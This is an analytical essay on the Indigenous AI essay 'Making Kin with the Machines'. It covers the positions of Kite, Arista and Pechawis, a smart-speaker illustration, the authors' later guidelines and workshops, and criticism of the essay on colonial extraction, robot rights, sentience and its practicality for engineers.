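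Kite seems to give two answers to the question of who can enter relationships. She first suggests that it is those with *interiority*, which the anthropologist Philippe Descola defines as what people usually call mind, soul or consciousness. A few paragraphs later she says she isn't arguing about which entities qualify, and that Lakota ontology makes such questions "irrelevant".

The two passages are consistent if everything has interiority, or might have it, because then the test excludes nothing. Kite's list of Lakota beings with interiority suggests this. It includes rocks, trees and weather, and also regalia and weapons, so things made by people can have it too. But a Lakota person still has to work out which stones, and presumably which machines, to form a relationship with. Lewis told The Good Robot that, as Kite likes to say, all stones are capable of speaking "but only some will speak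 to you". He added that people in some other traditions don't regard stones as relations at all.

Pechawis's sources are explicit about this selection. The dinner guests mostly wanted to keep AI out, and Goulet would let it in on a condition. In Kite's view, enslavement starts with leaving a being outside the circle. The guests also worried about exploitation, but concluded that AI should be kept out. Arista asks whether a relationship sustains land and people instead of setting a test for entry, so on her account someone could object to a particular AI system without denying that AI can be kin.

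The three also disagree about how much consciousness matters. In 2018, "Making Kin with the Machines" described fully intelligent AI and conscious AI as both far off. By late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though nobody has settled whether any of them is conscious. This affects Pechawis most, because he wants to welcome self-aware AIs that are curious about people. Kite's argument applies equally to the computers of 2018 and to later ones, and Arista's concern about who gains mana doesn't depend on what AI can do.

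Arista and Pechawis also differ on what to share with a machine. Pechawis hopes that an AI fluent in an Indigenous language could join in cultural life, while Arista wants to keep some knowledge under kapu. They could still agree in a given case, because Pechawis says that an invitation to ceremonies would depend on the AI and its hosts.

### An illustration: the home voice assistant

Suppose a company sells a cheap speaker that answers questions in English, plays music and orders goods. The company stores a family's requests on remote servers and uses them to improve the product. The essay doesn't discuss such a device, so the illustration below is inferred from the three accounts and from what Arista and Kite said later.

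In Marketplace's *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI* (2022), Arista observed that ready-made home devices train children in colonial languages rather than the languages their families are trying to revive. She also thought a Hawaiian-speaking version of Alexa, Amazon's assistant, could let learners practise without shame until they had the courage to speak with people. She would probably ask the makers to support Hawaiian, let Hawaiian experts correct the system and decide what it may learn, and share the gains with the people whose speech improves it. She would probably also expect users to correct its mistakes and go on to talk to their neighbours.

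Pechawis would want to know whose interests the speaker serves and what its developers assumed. A Cree family would then have to decide whether it belonged among their relatives, what to call it and what obligations that name gave them. Goulet's answer would allow them to call it *nisîmis* and still treat it very differently from a child. A device that passes the family's requests to a retailer would be a poor younger brother, so the dinner guest's email is quite relevant here.

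Kite would start with the raw materials, before a device reaches the factory. In her chapter she asks for fair wages for the people whose labour and land supply the materials, repair of the mined earth, and devices that owners can mend and recycle. She also asks makers to name a new device and announce it to everyone it affects. She wants people to consider at what point they start to respect things outside themselves, and says she isn't asking them to think of a computer as "sacred". Under her approach, users would keep the speaker for as long as it can be mended and return its materials afterwards, even when a new one is cheaper.

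A device could satisfy one of these accounts and fail another. A smart speaker might teach excellent Hawaiian but contain coltan from a war zone. Another might be made from recycled metal but speak only English and send data to a retailer. Kite wants research into computers that need no newly mined material, and she admits that some of her proposals aren't yet possible. Waiting for such a computer would delay devices for families who want to practise Hawaiian now.

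The demands on makers could become general rules more easily than the demands on users. An inspector anywhere can check a miner's wages or whether a case opens for repair, but *nisîmis* makes sense only to people who know what Cree speakers owe a younger sibling. Two years after "Making Kin with the Machines" raised the question of whether general guidelines were possible, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group published a first version. Under these guidelines, AI systems are part of the circle of relationships, but their "place and status" depend on each community's protocols. That is compatible with Goulet's proviso, but not with the view of most of Pechawis's dinner guests, who didn't want AI in the circle at all.

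## How the essay was cited and criticised

The essay's influence is clearest in its authors' own later work. The general guidelines of 2020 grew directly out of the essay. Lewis told The Good Robot that while writing it, he and his co-authors saw that they needed more people in the conversation and felt an obligation to talk with their communities. The Honolulu workshops followed in 2019.

### The authors' later work

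*Relation-Oriented AI* (Brown, Whaanga and Lewis, 2023) describes what became of the proposal. Thirty-five people took part in the workshops. The central question was whether communities should admit AI to the circle at all and, if so, by what steps. The jointly written parts of the essay had mostly assumed that they should.

Brown and colleagues cite the essay three times. They repeat its warning that people could end up enslaving their machines. They also use it to support the claims that Indigenous ways of knowing should guide decisions about AI and that kinship with animals, plants, wind and rock underlies the protocols for communicating with them. A protocol is a community's code of conduct, and one definition Brown and colleagues quote compares it to manners. Protocols matter more in the 2023 chapter than in the essay, because in the chapter a community admits a new being under its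 own protocols and may have to write new ones first.

Only two of the seven guidelines suggest that AI has any standing of its own. One places AI systems in the circle of relationships, and another would use Indigenous protocol to settle the "use, role, and rights of AI entities". The other five are about people and land, and include making AI systems accountable first to the communities they serve and giving those communities control of their own data. So kinship with machines had become a small part of a programme that was mainly about Indigenous control of technology. One theme of the workshops was AI as *skabe*, a helper, which participants saw as a middle ground between slave and tyrant. A helper can be a relative, but this role is more modest than the one in the essay, which tied everyone's flourishing to that of all their kin.

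Lewis's own language changed too. In the 2022 interview he called AI systems "incredibly powerful tools", although the essay had objected to treating them as tools. He said he was not making a "Luddite argument", since Indigenous people had survived by adapting to new technologies and developing their own. He wanted communities to adapt existing AI for now, and in the longer term to build "intelligent entities" that would help them, work with them and play with them. The essay had proposed including network daemons and robot dogs, which already existed, in the circle, so it is hard to reconcile the two positions by saying that today's AI is a tool and that communities might one day build kin.

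By then he was also asking what counts as intelligence. He told The Good Robot that machine learning had taken over AI research and narrowed the field's idea of intelligence. He contrasted this "impoverished" intelligence with "abundant" intelligences. He said that being an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community includes contributing to the wellbeing of the people and territory around him, and that what makes him intelligent there might not make him so in American society. Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez developed the idea in *Abundant Intelligences* (2024), which sets out a research programme for designing AI from Indigenous knowledge systems. The idea is closer to Ito's complaint about reduction than to the essay's argument about kinship.

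Lewis also described a more welcoming view of AI than any Pechawis had reported. A knowledge keeper had told him that when machine learning finds patterns too small or too large for humans to notice, it is like having a vision. The man thought people should be excited to have "another set of views on reality". But he valued the machine for what it could show people, which is compatible with thinking of it as a very good instrument.

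Kite has stayed closest to the original argument. In an artist's talk quoted in ArtReview's *Kite*, she again described computers as stones. Her installation *Wičháȟpi Wóihanbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024) combines video and sound with actual stones and a mirror.

### Readers and commentators

Muriam Fancy wrote an approving summary of the essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2021, and the institute reprinted it in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). She covers all three first-person parts and urges everyone to read the original. But she says the essay's purpose was to "build upon" extended intelligence, and doesn't mention that the authors disagreed with Ito or that they objected to putting human flourishing first. She also writes that, when Pechawis consulted his friends, acceptance depended on how human or natural the AI was, but she leaves out that most of them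 opposed the idea.

The disagreement with Ito is clearer in *Issue 6*, a magazine from New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program. It covered a keynote that Kite and Lewis gave under the essay's title. The writer overstates the essay by saying that its kinship model "dismantles any notion that humans matter more" than their environments. The essay denies that humans are the centre of creation, but this doesn't mean that every being matters equally, and Goulet's remark about the giraffe and the grandchild suggests that some matter more than others.

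In *Do You Believe in Aliens?*, an essay for the online art magazine Momus, the artist Kira Xonorika takes up Kite's argument about stones from "Making Kin with the Machines". She connects it with the Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer's account of a "grammar of animacy", and concludes that there is intelligence in the land and that human intelligence is a poor standard for judging other kinds. She also introduces the Guaraní idea of *jopói*, which once meant "what's mine is yours" but came to mean simply a gift under Spanish colonisation. She treats it as a protocol for relations with human and non-human kin, including AI. The older meaning is close to Kite's emphasis on reciprocity, though Xonorika focuses more on the intelligence in stones than on the people who mine them.

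In 2022 *Wired* published an essay about LaMDA, a chatbot that a Google engineer had publicly declared sentient. The essay drew on Kite to argue that people needn't wait for proof of sapience (human-like reason) before treating something with respect. It also warned that companies can exploit people's attachment to machines. The two points are compatible because a person can treat a chatbot respectfully without trusting the company behind it.

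Other references are minor. The Social Science Research Council lists the essay with its opening lines, and a 2019 MetaFilter post, *AI, Indigenous Epistemologies and the Circle of Relationships*, quotes a passage from it. *NAEL* (2025), a paper that proposes a "non-anthropocentric ethical logic" for AI, cites Lewis's 2023 chapter "Imagining Indigenous AI".

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway used the phrase "making kin" in the subtitle of a 2016 book, before Lewis and his co-authors did, so writers who use it may not have read them. Klumbytė (2022), in *Algorithmic Kinning*, builds on Haraway and doesn't cite "Making Kin with the Machines", but she still raises a problem for it. Lewis and colleagues ask whether people should admit machines to their circle, while Klumbytė points out that algorithms already sort people into groups, usually by likeness, and so help to decide who is connected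 to whom. She takes the example of DNA tests from the Indigenous scholar Kim TallBear. The tests encourage people to think of tribal membership as a matter of race, and they miss adoption and ties to particular land. Software may therefore shape kinship among a community's members before the community has decided whether software can be kin.

### Does kinship flatter AI's owners?

There is little published criticism of "Making Kin with the Machines". The *Wired* essay engages with Kite but is largely sympathetic to her. The other critics discussed below argued against AI in general, against robot rights or against seeing a mind in a chatbot, but their objections still apply to "Making Kin with the Machines" to varying degrees.

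One of Pechawis's dinner guests had already objected to AI as exploitative and capitalist. King (2026) makes that case at length in *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, written for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an Indigenous organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. She sees AI as a continuation of colonialism, which infiltrates, occupies and then exploits. She argues that companies take people's data without real consent, that their data centres use up water and energy, and that the poorly paid workers abroad who label the data may have to look at violent material. King tells readers to stop using generative AI immediately.

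King says that in many Indigenous epistemologies water is a relative and an ancestor, though she doesn't mention the essay or discuss whether AI could be kin. Someone who shares the essay's belief in non-human kin can therefore reject AI because of what it does to those kin. For example, if a data centre drains a river, a person who regards the river as a relative has a reason not to accept AI as kin.

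Some of her figures are wrong. She says that a large data centre can use more than 500 million gallons of water a day, but that would be about 182 billion gallons a year, more than the 163.7 billion she later gives for all the data centres in the United States. Elsewhere she gives about 5 million gallons a day for a big centre, which is far more plausible. Her claim that AI doesn't work in practice is also out of date. Neither mistake weakens her argument much, because even 5 million gallons a day can be a serious loss in a dry place, and a machine that works well can still harm the people around it.

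Lewis and his co-authors could best reply that kinship gives people grounds for criticising a machine's owners. Kite's argument about mines implies that extraction is part of anyone's relationship with AI, and Arista would reject a system that enriched its owner by harming the land. Lewis and King also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. King writes that AI "on its own is simply a tool", and that it becomes a weapon in the hands of the colonial West. Lewis wants Indigenous communities to build systems for themselves. King's claim that anything made for capitalist gain will always put profit before humanity doesn't apply to a system that a community builds for its own use. Such a system would still need electricity and metals, so her environmental objection would remain.

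King also cites Whaanga, Lewis's co-author in 2023 and 2024, who asks in the title of an essay whether AI is "the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples". People who work on Indigenous AI evidently take the danger seriously. King also mentions that Amazon removed a "questionable" book for learning Plains Cree after accusations that its author didn't exist and that AI had written it. Pechawis wanted AI to learn Cree so that it could join in Cree life, but if the accusations were right, someone used AI to write and sell a book on the language without involving a Cree speaker.

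A company could also adopt the language of kinship and ignore the obligations. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes Replika, a companion chatbot that has had more than 25 million registered users. Its owner charged $19.99 a month for relationship features, such as having the chatbot as a romantic partner or spouse. The chatbot was close to an artificial relative, but the company could alter it overnight. When the company changed its personality in 2023, some users' mental health got worse, according to a Harvard Business School study that the paper cites.

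The essay's only safeguard against such a product is its readers' understanding of what kinship demands. The 2020 guidelines are a better safeguard because they set two conditions that a company doesn't accept merely by calling its product a friend. Communities would control their data, and AI systems developed for them would be accountable to them first.

### Concern for machines and concern for people

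Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk gave the best-known version of another objection in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They argued that robots are artefacts through which people act, not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. In their view, the debate about robot rights distracts from the harm AI is already doing to people through biased systems, exploited labour and the loss of privacy. They were criticising philosophers of robot rights, and "Making Kin with the Machines" doesn't propose a list of rights for machines. But it does warn against enslaving them, which would be impossible if Birhane and van Dijk are right.

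The human work of labelling data strengthens this objection. King says that annotating an hour of video takes 800 hours of human work, and concludes that "AI is actually people". That is an exaggeration, but a reader who worries whether a chatbot is a slave could easily overlook the workers who trained it.

The record of the essay's authors is a good reply to the charge of distraction. Pechawis wrote about governments and corporations, Arista wrote about who gains power and wealth, and Kite later asked for fair wages for those who supply a computer's materials. Her demand could easily be extended to the people who label data. Most of the later guidelines protect people and land. An interest in kinship with machines hasn't kept these writers from addressing the problems Birhane and van Dijk care about, though it could still distract readers who remember only the title.

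This reply doesn't justify the comparison with slavery, which holds only if machines can be wronged. Lewis and colleagues also make the weaker argument that people who get used to commanding human-like servants will treat other people worse. That would be a reason to be polite to a voice assistant even if it can't be wronged. But this is a claim about human psychology, and the essay doesn't test it.

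### Can something be kin if it feels nothing?

Many philosophers think that only sentient beings have moral status, meaning that others owe them consideration for their own sake. On this view, someone who smashes a stone may wrong its owner but can't wrong the stone. The philosopher Parisa Moosavi (2024), whose work Pasandi and Pasandi discuss, makes the related argument that machine learning doesn't bring machines any closer to having "a good of one's own". If she is right, it makes no sense to say that an AI flourishes, and the essay's last sentence can't apply to it.

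*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) doesn't list the essay in its references, but its argument is awkward for the essay because the two share much of their outlook. Schmer-Galunder argues that people become persons through their relationships, and she criticises AI developers for assuming that everyone is a self-contained individual. She also notes that Indigenous American traditions extend personhood to animals and plants, but she doesn't extend it to chatbots. When a chatbot says "I love you", she writes, the form is perfect but nobody is there. She compares users to the Pacific islanders who, in the story of the "cargo cults", built bamboo control towers after the Second World War in the hope of bringing back the American cargo planes.

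Schmer-Galunder is right that a chatbot's words are weak evidence of feeling, since it learned them from people who had feelings. But she doesn't prove that chatbots have no minds. Pasandi and Pasandi think nobody can settle whether they do, because people infer an animal's feelings partly from its biological similarity to themselves, and this method fails with machines.

Kite's account avoids this difficulty because she never asks anyone to believe what a chatbot says about itself. She bases her case for respecting computers on stones and spirits, so it would apply equally to a computer that only did arithmetic. This makes her position consistent, but if someone doubts that we owe stones anything, learning that a computer came from stones gives them no more reason to respect it.

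Pasandi and Pasandi take a third approach, looking at relationships rather than morally relevant properties. In this they resemble the philosopher David Gunkel, who was criticising the search for such properties in 2012, before the essay appeared. They sort human–AI interactions into four tiers. The lowest two require little more than transparency, and only a sustained relationship that affects a person's feelings or identity brings further duties. They use tiers because they worry about "moral inflation", in which people end up with obligations to thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners. Kite would not see this as a problem, since she already includes rocks and weather. A defender of the essay could also agree with Goulet that a thermostat might be kin and still be owed very little.

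Under Pasandi and Pasandi's framework, the company behind Replika should tell users that the product is designed to create attachment, help them through changes to it, protect vulnerable people, watch for dependency and disclose its environmental impact. Nearly all of these duties protect users, and none is owed to Replika. The framework shows that relationships with AI can create duties even if the AI isn't sentient, but the duties fall on companies and benefit people. This supports a good deal of what Lewis and his co-authors want in practice, but not their further claim that people should respect AI as kin.

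Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment by Ladak and colleagues (2024) as support for the relational approach. Its 1,163 participants were more willing to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully towards others, made independent decisions and expressed emotion. This shows how people decide, but they may decide badly. A company can give a product a face and an emotional voice whether or not it deserves moral consideration, so a community that chose its kin by these cues would leave much of the choice to manufacturers.

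### What can an engineer do with it?

"Making Kin with the Machines" gives a programmer very little to act on. It proposes treating AI with respect and reciprocity but contains no method for building a respectful system or for checking whether one has succeeded. Lewis and his co-authors may reply that they were writing a 5,000-word answer to a manifesto and that the details had to come from particular communities, but their later work answers the criticism better than that reply does.

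Some of the guidelines that Brown and colleagues describe are easy to turn into requirements. If a community decides who may collect and use its data, a developer can ask permission, record the terms and limit access. Others are much vaguer, such as the guideline that AI systems should "understand" how humans and non-humans depend on each other. Nobody has said what would count as success. No computer built from newly mined metal fully meets a rule of doing no harm from mining to disposal, so makers can use the rule to compare products but hardly as a pass-or-fail test.

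The workshops also produced prototypes. Ashley Cordes worked out how blockchain, a shared digital ledger, could combine with AI to write contracts that express her Coquille community's ideas of "trust and care". Michelle Lee Brown designed a virtual eel elder that teaches Basque protocols, drawing on the Basque people's relations with eels. Brown and her co-authors call these "conceptual prototypes" and report no results from users. The projects show that designers can base specific designs on kinship, but not yet that these designs work better than other software.

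Other writers have also tried to turn kinship into practical procedures. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (2025) describes kinship and reciprocity as "operational imperatives". This means building consent, accountability and care into every stage of a technology's governance, and recognising Indigenous authority from the start instead of consulting people afterwards. An organisation could do most of this without regarding any machine as kin.

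Lewis responds more directly to engineers who think all this is outside their job. He told The Good Robot that a system can be mathematically correct and still have badly biased consequences. His example was camera surveillance in Britain. Engineers can remove every error from a facial recognition system without asking whether it is acceptable to watch a whole town. He thinks engineers are not excused from asking, and that those who ignore the question are doing poor engineering.

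That is a fair demand, but it is hardest to meet in the systems that matter most. Lewis thinks good technology responds to local conditions and doesn't assume a "universal" user. The largest AI companies sell the same few models to people all over the world. They could still respect data rights and clean up their supply chains, but they couldn't follow every community's protocols at once, which may conflict. In late 2021 Lewis helped run a small trial workshop at MIT with the Anishinaabe language keeper Alan Corbiere, the computer scientist Jim Glass and the artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. Work on that scale suits his approach, but changing how most AI is made would take a very large number of such groups.
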